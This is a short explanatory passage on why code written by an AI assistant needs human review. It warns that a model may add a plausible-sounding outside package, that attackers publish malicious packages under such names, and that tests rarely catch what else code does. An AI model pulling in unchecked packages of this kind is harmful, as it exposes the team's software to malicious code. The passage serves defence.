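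Code that an AI assistant writes also needs a second reader. A model may add an outside software package because its name sounds right, and attackers can publish malicious packages under such names. The reader should check that each new package is needed and comes from the expected publisher. Automated tests can confirm that the program does what the team wanted, but they rarely reveal what else it does.
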